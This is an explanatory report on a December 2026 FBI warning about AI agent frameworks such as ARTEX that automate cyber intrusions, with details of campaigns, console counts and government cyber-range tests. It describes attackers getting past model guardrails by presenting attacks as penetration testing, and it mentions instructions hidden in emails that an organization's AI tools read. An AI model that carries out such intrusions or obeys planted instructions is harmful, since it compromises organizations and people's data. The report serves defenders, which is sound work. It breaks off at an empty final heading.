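# The FBI's December 2026 warning about automated AI cyberattacks

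## What did the FBI warn of on 5 December 2026?

On 5 December 2026 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the national police and domestic intelligence agency of the United States, warned that attackers are using AI agents to automate break-ins at government bodies and companies around the world. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with software tools, reads the results and continues. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of online crime, published the warning as public service announcement I-120526-PSA, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government and Private Sector* (2026).

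The FBI wrote the announcement for organizations, particularly those with publicly accessible Internet applications, self-service portals, cloud systems, or systems shared with partners and suppliers. Despite its name, it contains little for the general public. Most of it is technical, with signs that help security teams recognize the attacks, followed by a long list of recommended changes.

The warning centers on ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that coordinates AI agents to carry out stages of an intrusion. Its developer released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organization authorizes someone to try to break into its systems to find weaknesses. Attackers were using it within weeks. The FBI calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies must use for AI.

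The word "broader" in that sentence implies that removing one tool would not end the problem. The developer had already withdrawn ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. "Largely" allows for some human involvement. The Hacker News reported in *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) that people were still picking the targets and supervising the agents in every campaign documented by then.

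### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker rarely lands directly on the thing worth stealing, so security specialists describe an intrusion as a series of stages. The FBI had used such a series three weeks earlier, in its first alert on the subject, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). There it sorted the activity it had seen according to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the nonprofit organization MITRE maintains. In outline the stages are these:

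1. Reconnaissance. The attacker surveys the target from outside, looking for systems that answer over the Internet and for places to log in. In the ARTEX cases the agents also tested what each stolen cloud credential would let them do. (A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity.)
2. Initial access. The attacker gets into a first system. Some of the ways in were flaws in software. Others were leaked credentials, weak administrator passwords, or a trusted connection from a partner company.
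3. Foothold. The attacker arranges to be able to return, for instance by installing a remote-control program or adding a new credential to an existing application.
4. Privilege escalation. The attacker turns limited access into an administrator's powers.
5. Internal reconnaissance and lateral movement. The attacker surveys the network from within and moves from the first machine to others. The FBI recorded agents listing more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and machines, and looking for computers that lacked a particular security product.
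6. Exfiltration. The attacker copies data out.

Intrusions do not always follow the list in order. Someone who starts with a stolen administrator credential can skip the fourth stage, and an attack can stall halfway. The FBI recorded AI agents trying to move on to the servers that control logins for a whole network, but security software on the machines blocked them.

Each stage of an attack produces information, such as a list of systems, a set of permissions or a password, that an attacker has to read before deciding on the next step. An AI agent can do both in seconds. The FBI said that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting an organization to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. It also judged that the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once.

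### Three federal alerts in three weeks

The alert of 13 November was a FLASH, the FBI's format for technical warnings to network defenders, and covered a single tool, ARTEX. The bureau traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August 2026 and listed ten sectors among the targets, including financial services, government, semiconductors and law. The alert also described two campaigns. One targeted South Korean financial institutions, and the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. The other ran through ConnectWise, which sells software to IT service providers.

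The wording on the second of these seems to have changed after publication. In the early text, the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 downstream tenants, a tenant being one customer's separate area within a shared cloud service. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a copy reprinted on 19 November under the bureau's name, has "attempted sign-ins to" the same number. The Hacker News, relaying Microsoft's findings on the case, also describes attempts, so the later wording is the one to rely on. Quoting an early copy of the November alert would overstate the damage, because attempted sign-ins are much less serious than actual access.

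The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and advises other organizations, issued the second alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). Its web page is dated 30 November, and CISA emailed the text to subscribers the next morning. Press reports about the document therefore give different dates. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) gives 30 November, while *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the attacks on 1 December.

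CISA calls an attack framework an "agentic offensive framework". The agency named five of them, ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. It also reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents", which affected critical infrastructure operators and civilian bodies of the federal government as well as state, local, tribal and territorial governments. According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organizations and use a greater variety of routes, but the attackers' techniques and the weaknesses they exploit remain the same.

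Other governments issued similar warnings. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) groups CISA's alert with those from Switzerland, Italy and Germany, all of which describe familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. CISA linked to British and Canadian warnings, and Canada's cyber security centre contributed to the American text. On 1 December, FBI director Kash Patel promoted Countershift on social media. Zurier describes it as the bureau's six-step approach to strengthening resilience and keeping essential services running.

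### What the December notice added

The FBI asked organizations to read its 5 December notice together with the November alert. According to a comparison by The Hacker News, the December notice extends the warning from one tool, ARTEX, to the whole class of such tools. It also adds law enforcement to the list of targets, which already included government, and updates the technical indicators and advice. CISA had warned about the whole class a few days before the FBI did, and had named more of the tools.

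The two FBI documents give different starting dates. In November, the bureau described misuse of ARTEX since at least August 2026. In December, it described AI-enabled campaigns since at least October 2026. ARTEX attacks are AI-enabled, so October cannot be the start of all AI-enabled attacks. The FBI does not explain the difference, but August is probably the earliest misuse of ARTEX it was prepared to confirm, and October is probably when the particular campaigns that prompted the second notice began, including those against law enforcement. AI-assisted intrusion began before either date, since The Hacker News was already covering attackers' use of HexStrike in September 2025.

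The most concrete addition is a set of indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or file names that suggest an intrusion. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports 102 network addresses. The FBI asks organizations to investigate an address before blocking it. Cloud providers reassign addresses between customers, so one that an attacker used in the autumn may now belong to a harmless business. The bureau also separates traces specific to ARTEX, such as the tool's name in file names, from behaviour it associates with AI agents in general: fast decisions, quick reworking of failed requests, and use of newly found credentials.

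The FBI also describes what the attackers were using the addresses for. Nearly all of the listed activity belongs to the first two stages. The attackers were mapping login pages and programming interfaces, studying how sign-in works at a given organization, and trying passwords against accounts. Some of the responses they had saved were plain refusals that asked the visitor to sign in. This is good evidence of large-scale automated probing, but it doesn't support the FBI's further claim that the attacks were automated all the way to data theft. The evidence for that claim is in the November alert and the incident reports of security companies.

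### Why the FBI writes "Super Intelligence"

The term "Super Intelligence" in the title of the FBI's December notice comes from an instruction about vocabulary and does not describe how capable the attackers' software is. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies, including the FBI, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and public statements. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces the notice's wording to the order. CISA's alert uses the term for the same reason.

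The order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" without changing which technologies the term covers. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition of Super Intelligence as whatever an existing federal statute defines as artificial intelligence. That statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have defined, which would include a spam filter. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), also reads the order as changing federal terminology but not the range of technologies under federal law, unless Congress amends the statute. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft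 a new definition for Congress.

Giella notes that AI developers, unlike the government, typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The FBI's alerts describe nothing like that, and "SI" can be read as "AI" throughout the notice without changing its meaning. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so its users connect it to models from other companies. The FBI reports that the most common models on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations were low-cost ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

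### What the FBI left out

The notice contains few details about the attacks. As The Hacker News pointed out, the FBI names no victims and gives no count of incidents. Skinner adds that the bureau did not specify which government or law enforcement agencies the attackers had targeted, identify the people or groups responsible, or announce any arrests or charges. The FBI also gives no measure of how automated a "largely automated" attack is. It says its technical details come from reports made to it and its own investigations, but readers cannot check how many of either there were.

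CISA went slightly further, referring to "numerous incidents", but its alert gives no figure and, as The Hacker News observed, does not distinguish attempts from break-ins. When Greig asked how many federal agencies were affected, a spokesperson declined to elaborate.

The notice establishes that federal investigators have seen AI-driven attacks on several kinds of organization, but it cannot support an estimate of how common they are or how often they succeed. Other news from the period does little to fill that gap. The alerts came out during a run of reported security incidents at federal departments, including Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, which Greig lists in the same article. But CISA's alert mentions none of them, and the timing is weak evidence of a common cause. There were also widespread technology outages that autumn, but Skinner reports that officials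 attributed most of them to technical faults.

### The reasoning behind the advice

The FBI gives five reasons for its recommendations. Automated attacks quickly chain together minor misconfigurations (weaknesses in a system's settings rather than its code) until they gain administrative control, so defenders should first fix the ones that lie on a path to something valuable. The attacks also move faster than people can respond. Containment, which means stopping an intrusion from spreading by revoking a credential or isolating a machine, should therefore begin automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. Attackers take over machine accounts, which are used by software rather than people, because the accounts' activity blends into normal business. The FBI recommends giving these accounts credentials that expire quickly and permit only one task. Attackers can also hide instructions in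 the emails, invoices or customer tickets that an organization's AI tools read, so those tools should need human approval to make payments or change records or settings. Finally, traditional penetration testing is only occasional and measures resistance to attackers who work at human speed. The FBI wants automated testing to find the openings before automated attackers do.

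## How does AI attack software carry out an intrusion?

Attackers have long used automation. A conventional scanner sends a fixed series of checks to thousands of machines and lists the responses. A person must then read the list and decide what to try next. An AI attack framework uses a language model to read the results and choose the next step, so the work can continue without a person directing it.

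### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so the framework around it has to carry out actions such as scanning a network. The framework sends the model a description of the goal, the tools available and the results so far, and the model replies with the next action. The framework carries out that action, records the output and prompts the model again. This cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or has no more actions to try, or until the operator stops it.

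For example, an operator might target an eighty-person furniture wholesaler with a public website, a supplier portal and a cloud storage account full of orders. The operator asks the software for the customer records. The software divides that goal into tasks, such as listing all the company's Internet-facing systems, finding their login pages and searching for leaked passwords. AI agents then carry out these tasks with the same scanners and password-testing programs that professional security testers use.

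One scan finds an old supplier portal that the company replaced two years ago but never switched off. An agent sends it a request and gets back an error message. The model uses the error to work out what input the portal requires, and the agent sends a corrected request, whereas a conventional scanner would record a failure and move on. After several rounds, the portal returns a file it should have protected, which contains a password.

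The password was meant for the portal's database, but companies often reuse passwords, so the agent tries it on the wholesaler's other systems. The password opens the cloud storage account. The software then plans its next tasks around what that account can reach. Meanwhile, it is running the same loop against two hundred other companies. Most of those attempts fail, at little cost to the operator.

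The time saved between steps adds up. In an intrusion of thirty steps, a person who needs ten minutes to read each result and choose the next move spends five hours on that alone, while an agent that needs ten seconds spends five minutes.

Google's threat researchers have seen the main parts of this loop in real attackers' systems. CyberInsider reports that the researchers found criminals and state-backed groups building agent systems that scan targets, troubleshoot failures and harvest credentials. One financially motivated group used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours.

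### How ARTEX works

The ARTEX framework divides the work among several specialized agents. According to the FBI's November alert, the operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX translates it into commands for the agents to execute. ARTEX then needs little from the operator, although people still choose the targets.

The framework runs on the attacker's own server, and the operator controls it through a console, a web page on that server. A victim's machine therefore contains no copy of ARTEX to find, as The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) points out. The victim sees only the agents' requests and whatever the agents leave behind.

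An ARTEX attack usually starts with a quick scan for weak spots, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026). The agents then try to get in through simple flaws and exposed or stolen passwords. Once inside, they target databases, mailboxes and other stores of sensitive information. This produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which the attackers accept because the agents may finish before anyone responds.

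The techniques in the FBI's table mostly exploit ordinary security failures. Some web applications accepted whatever a visitor sent without checking it, some did not check whether the visitor had logged in, and some included an administrator's password in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Agents also used stolen settings for remote-access systems and forged the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. After getting in, they reset passwords to take over accounts, created new administrator accounts, started cloud machines with powerful permissions, and read passwords stored on the network.

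### The models behind the agents

The FBI says ARTEX can use outside models, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. DeepSeek's Flash models dominate attackers' installations.

The FBI says the Flash models are popular because they are capable enough, cost relatively little, and showed no visible guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing. Price matters more in an agent loop than in a chat because the framework calls the model at every step for every target. A small difference in the cost of each reply becomes large over a campaign against hundreds of organizations.

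Guardrails are hard to design because an authorized tester and an attacker may send a model exactly the same request. Only the tester has the target's permission, and the model can't easily check that. A developer that refuses all such requests to avoid serving attackers also loses legitimate customers.

Some attackers avoid paying for AI models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an operation that Amazon investigated, in which ARTEX users stole the keys that companies use to access AI models and used them to run the AI that searched for more keys.

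The FBI doesn't say how many installations it or other researchers examined, so its finding about DeepSeek describes the attackers they could observe. More careful groups may use different models.

### From release to withdrawal

The FBI says ARTEX was released on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, in July 2026, while Greig says August. Greig describes the developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had given the tool a star, the site's equivalent of a bookmark.

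On 8 October the developer publicly acknowledged that malicious actors had abused ARTEX, denied responsibility for their crimes and withdrew the code. By then people had copied the code more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). An English translation appeared the same day and had nearly 18,500 stars by 24 November, around ten times the estimate for the original. The FBI also lists modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO.

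Researchers have tried to measure how widely ARTEX has spread by searching the Internet for its consoles, which are easy to recognize because every version displays the same small icon. Their totals differ because they counted different things. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) gives a figure from Censys, a company that scans the Internet, and Greig traces the FBI's slightly higher number to Censys as well. The Hacker News reports a count from a longer series of scans.

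| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | 1,465 | Machines with an exposed console in early November |
| FBI | Over 1,600 | Exposed consoles in early November |
| The Hacker News | About 4,200 | Consoles online in the final week of data, which ended on 24 November |
| The Hacker News | 8,427 | All consoles seen at any time from 1 June to 24 November |

The largest number is a running total, so it includes consoles that had long since disappeared. Half of them stayed reachable for eight days or less. It also counts network addresses, so a console that moved to another server appears twice. The figure of about 4,200 is better to compare with the early-November counts. That comparison suggests that the number online more than doubled in about three weeks, but it is rough because the scans differed.

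Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. Researchers had found fewer than ten new consoles a week in August, and found between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. The withdrawal came too late to stop this growth, because the copies needed for it already existed on 8 October, when only 831 consoles had appeared. Press coverage of the attacks and the English translation probably did more to spread ARTEX than the withdrawal did, although The Hacker News presents the growth as the result of a takedown that backfired.

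Many of the consoles belong to researchers studying the tool or to red teams, specialists whom organizations hire to simulate attacks. Others may belong to people who installed ARTEX out of curiosity and lost interest within a week. Short lifespans are consistent with that explanation, but also with criminals changing servers often. Four fifths of the consoles with a readable title had a Chinese interface, which shows only which version someone installed, not where that person was.

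TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed installations found in early November were used alongside other malicious tools. Some of these installations may belong to legitimate testers, who also use what the article calls "offensive security tooling", so a tenth is not a firm minimum for the attackers' share. All of these counts also miss consoles behind firewalls or on private networks, where a competent attacker has good reason to put them. The counts are therefore decent evidence of how quickly people took up ARTEX, but a poor guide to how many attackers use it.

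### Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI

The four other frameworks CISA named work much like ARTEX, according to The Hacker News. In public reporting, they differ mainly in their age and how widely people use them.

HexStrike has the longest record of abuse, with press reports going back to September 2025. Cyber Strike AI, usually written CyberStrikeAI, is open source. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security analyzed servers running AI-enabled hacking tools around the world. ARTEX accounted for 46% of them, CyberStrikeAI for about 28%, PentAGI for 14%, and several other tools for the rest.

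ARTEX leads every other framework by a wide margin in the large console count. The data for that count begin in June 2026, so they leave out some earlier use of Cairn and PentAGI, which are older than ARTEX and were already online before then. ARTEX also ranks first in the Canadian figures, but it accounts for less than half of the total, so a defense built to recognize only ARTEX would miss most of the servers in that analysis.

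### Are the techniques really the same?

CISA bases its advice on its claim that these frameworks make familiar attacks faster and more numerous. If that's right, organizations need to apply existing kinds of defense more quickly and with fewer gaps, rather than find a new kind.

Other agencies also describe the weaknesses and techniques as familiar. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) titled its advice *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*), but it found nothing new in the weaknesses involved. It added that the agents were using common security software, which gave attackers no new capability. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) says of ARTEX, "None of these techniques are new." The new part,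 according to the Centre, is the ability to link, automate and repeat them across many targets.

These statements combined are weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be, because the agencies work closely together and the Canadian centre contributed to CISA's alert. The FBI's table is more direct evidence, since the bureau could fit the activity it saw into the existing ATT&CK catalogue. But the catalogue's categories are broad. One covers the exploitation of any public-facing application, including an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

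Like CISA, Google presents speed as the new element, though in more dramatic language. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote with Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". Another Google finding more seriously challenges the idea that only speed has changed. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports Google's finding that a framework turned software flaws into usable attacks by itself, in real operations. Attackers have always done this, but it used to take a skilled person, and now more people can do it.

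Scale can also change who is at risk. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they spent their time on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only uniform automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough to examine a small company's custom software, forgotten web addresses and old code as patiently as a human specialist would. This is a new threat to the furniture wholesaler, even though each step of the attack is familiar.

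CISA's claim holds up well for the individual steps of the attacks observed through November 2026. It is less useful for judging how much danger an organization is in, because a company that was safe mainly since no skilled attacker had bothered to look at it has lost that protection.

### What the strongest models can do

CISA's claim may also soon be out of date, because it describes attacks that agencies had already seen. The best evidence of what more capable models could do comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. It runs models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks.

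In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results from the hardest one, a corporate network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two models, both from OpenAI, compromised it without human help in every run they completed. They found attack paths that its designers had not intended.

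GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested for comparison, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

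The conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Real defenders sometimes do stop agents, as the FBI's account of blocked attempts to reach login servers shows. But these conditions don't account for the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post whose title is much more alarming than the agency's advice of the previous month. The two are compatible, because the earlier advice concerned what attackers were doing, while the post concerned what the best models had become able to do.

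The tests didn't cover the models that attackers mostly use. AISI reported on three OpenAI models and no DeepSeek ones, and said it expected to test other companies' leading models later. The results for the two Astra models may not apply to an ARTEX user running a cheap Flash model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that even models from the same company can differ in what they can do.

Cheap models do well enough against poorly protected targets. Some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours, much less time than the quickest Astra run. The times aren't directly comparable, because the Astra test required the model to complete a whole simulated attack, but the most likely reason for much of the difference is that the real organizations were easier to break into.

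## What attacks stand behind the warning, and how much did people still do?

The FBI named no campaigns in its December notice and only two in its November alert, so most details about the attacks come from security companies. Microsoft can see sign-ins to its cloud services, while CrowdStrike and the Israeli company Dream obtained some of the attackers' files. All three sell protection against such attacks, and outsiders can check little of what they report.

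### South Korean financial institutions

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) appeared on 7 October, the day before the developer withdrew ARTEX. CrowdStrike had found servers linked to a targeted campaign against South Korean financial institutions, and it reported that the attackers, whom it could not identify, had stolen data. The FBI describes the campaign as financially motivated and later said the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

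This is the clearest case of harm from an ARTEX campaign, because the attackers succeeded in taking data and there is an estimate of how many people were affected. It is weaker evidence about automation, because one can't tell from a count of stolen records whether an agent or a person found the database and ordered the copying.

Attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that Storm-3358, a financially motivated group, began using the tool against the financial sector in October. (Microsoft gives a "Storm" number to groups it hasn't fully characterized.) *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (Jones, 2026) calls that campaign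 the latest in a wave of attacks using ARTEX and similar tools. CrowdStrike's unknown attacker may be a group that Microsoft tracks under its own label, so these reports may describe the same people.

### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

The second campaign in the FBI's November alert ran through ConnectWise. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group has been active since 2021 and usually steals data. Microsoft says the group had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organizations since at least September.

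In October the group first used automation to guess passwords. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group targeted 327 accounts at eight organizations over four days ending on 14 October, with more than 151,000 failed logins. None of the guesses worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Greig quotes Microsoft as saying that nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout response, which helps explain the failures because the system was refusing further attempts on those accounts.

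The next day the group turned to ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that backs up customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. To do this, its applications have standing permission to enter each customer's tenant. The attackers had stolen the applications' credentials, so they could sign in as the applications without any employee's password. Their agents tried this at more than 2,250 tenants.

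In some of those tenants, the agents got in and then surveyed the user directory, added credentials to applications so that they could return, and made changes involving groups and privileged roles. Kapko reports that Microsoft found this activity in "multiple customer environments" but did not say how many customers the group had compromised. Microsoft also cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the attackers took data. ConnectWise shut down several services on 17 October and began restoring them four days later.

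Microsoft linked the attack to Storm-0940 because network addresses that ConnectWise had published matched ones from Microsoft's own investigations. Addresses can pass from one user to another, as the FBI warns, but a match within a few days is much stronger evidence than one across several months.

Kapko gives 2,900 a minute as the peak rate of failed logins during the password guessing, but also quotes Microsoft as saying that the group reached the 2,250 tenants at "2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". Both figures probably come from a single measurement of the failed guessing, so the widely repeated number probably doesn't describe the part of the operation that worked.

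### The three-hour figure

The FBI's November alert probably took its figure of under three hours from Microsoft, which reported that Storm-0940 gained privileged access that quickly in several attacks. The alert cites the same reference for this figure and for the number of ConnectWise tenants. Canadian officials may have separately confirmed the speed, since Greig reports that they said they had dealt with incidents in which attackers gained privileged cloud access equally fast.

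The three-hour figure describes the quickest successes. Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, although it did gain lasting privileged access "at many organizations in a brief time". The measured time also ends before any data leaves. Some of the speed may come from what the attackers already had, because someone with a powerful application's credentials may need only one sign-in to gain privileged access. Three hours is therefore a reasonable worst case for defenders to plan around, but a poor estimate of how long a typical AI-driven intrusion takes.

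### How the FBI's ConnectWise claim changed

A copy of the November alert saved on 16 November has the FBI's first wording, that the compromise "enabled access" to the tenants. The FBI later changed this to "attempted sign-ins", the wording that two local news sites, JC Post and Hays Post, republished on 19 November.

The FBI almost certainly made this change itself, because the news sites left the surrounding sentences as they were and a local editor would have had little reason to rewrite one technical phrase. The republished text has no correction note, so anyone who saved or quoted the first version would have had no reason to check for changes.

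Under the first version, a group aligned with the Chinese state had access to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organizations. Under the second, the group tried a stolen key on that many organizations' systems and got into an unknown number of them.

Others had made the same mistake earlier. On 22 October, Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) objected to a headline claiming that a Chinese AI agent had hacked all of those tenants, because Microsoft's claim was narrower. Microsoft's own wording was ambiguous, since an attacker who "reached" a tenant may have got inside it or only tried to. A ConnectWise customer on the list therefore has reason to check for new credentials and changed permissions, but being listed doesn't prove there was a break-in.

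### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), CrowdStrike traced the attacks, which began on 17 October, to a single ARTEX server. The evidence is unusually direct because the server intermittently exposed the attackers' tools, their target files and transcripts of the agents' work, and CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts.

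Over eleven days, the group targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the attackers had broken into nine of them and carried out further activity there. The Hacker News later specified that they had planted malware. At least twelve other organizations faced password guessing and scans for credentials, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX: Spionage mit KI-Agenten auf DeepSeek* (2026).

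Nine out of 200 is less than 5%. The true share could be higher, because CrowdStrike can confirm only the break-ins it has evidence of. But even a low success rate is worthwhile when each attempt takes little effort, and some of the successes were valuable. CrowdStrike says that the group carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably compromised a third, and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny points out that, as of early November, neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press account it drew on cited confirmation from any government or victim.

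CrowdStrike also measured the agents' pace at more than 1,500 commands an hour, 37 times the speed of a human, according to the Thai outlet bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). That implies a human rate of about 40 commands an hour. Wrong requests also add to the count, so the agents didn't necessarily progress 37 times as fast as a human.

*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that one intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) on planning alone. Much of that was probably repetition, because a framework sends earlier results back to the model at each step.

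Trent also reports that the agents deliberately avoided machines protected by endpoint detection software, which watches for suspicious behavior on individual computers. CrowdStrike sells such software, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The FBI describes agents looking for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's Falcon product. This supports the claim, unless the bureau got that observation from CrowdStrike.

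Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda may overlap. Microsoft and CrowdStrike choose their own names for the groups they track, so the same group can have two names. Both companies date their group's activity from 2021, and both saw attacks in mid-October. Adding the two lists of targets could count some organizations twice.

### Attacks with other tools

The FBI presents ARTEX as one example of a wider shift, and several cases that did not involve ARTEX support that view. The most striking began in early July 2026, before attackers are known to have used the tool. The Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had attacked a government network in Asia over about four days. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* says Dream's researchers found the attackers' whole working archive of about 1,400 files.

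Up to eight agents worked in parallel, each with its own target or technique. In twelve waves of attacks they mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the operation extended to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and suppliers of government IT.

Taiwan confirmed a day after Dream's post that it had been the target (Al-Monitor, 2026). This is the only case here in which a victim government publicly supported a security company's account. The Taiwanese ministry referred to a new type of AI-derived threat and said that it had fully investigated the attack, but it did not name China or any other country as responsible. The confirmation supports Dream's claim that an AI-driven attack took place, but the detailed numbers still depend on Dream's reading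 of the archive.

In August, Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network equipment company Cisco, described a more modest use of AI. ReversingLabs summarizes a post by the Talos researcher Joey Chen about UAT-10147, a group of Chinese-speaking criminals who broke into government, media, technology and gaming organizations for money. The group targeted web servers with publicly known weaknesses. According to CyberExperts, it used AI to write attack plans and scripts, work out why an attempt had failed, and check whether it had succeeded. CyberExperts reads this as partial autonomy, a much weaker claim than Dream's.

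Attackers have also reportedly used Cairn and CyberStrikeAI, two of the frameworks that CISA named alongside ARTEX. Greig writes that Google found attackers using Cairn against US aerospace companies. He also writes that, according to Amazon, Chinese hackers used Cairn to break into several Asian universities and allegedly discovered a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covers attacks that CrowdStrike and the Russian security company Kaspersky documented. Between them, these attacks involved ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI.

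### CISA's "numerous incidents"

The company reports describe selected cases. Only government agencies can say how common such attacks are in the United States, but CISA cited just "numerous incidents" and didn't separate attempts from break-ins.

US federal law defines an "incident" broadly enough to include events that only imminently endanger a system. CISA says it also "responded to" these incidents, which suggests they were more serious than routine scanning. But a response could mean anything from advising an agency about suspicious sign-ins to rebuilding its network. The statement is therefore good evidence that attackers have used these frameworks against American targets, but not of how much damage they did.

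Private-sector figures are more specific, but they cover breaches of every kind, not only those involving AI. Greig cites incident response firms that told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. AI tools could explain much of that rise.

The same caution applies to the autumn's breaches at federal bodies, because Greig does not attribute any of them to an attack framework. Those bodies also included the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the US courts and the FBI.

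### Were the attacks autonomous?

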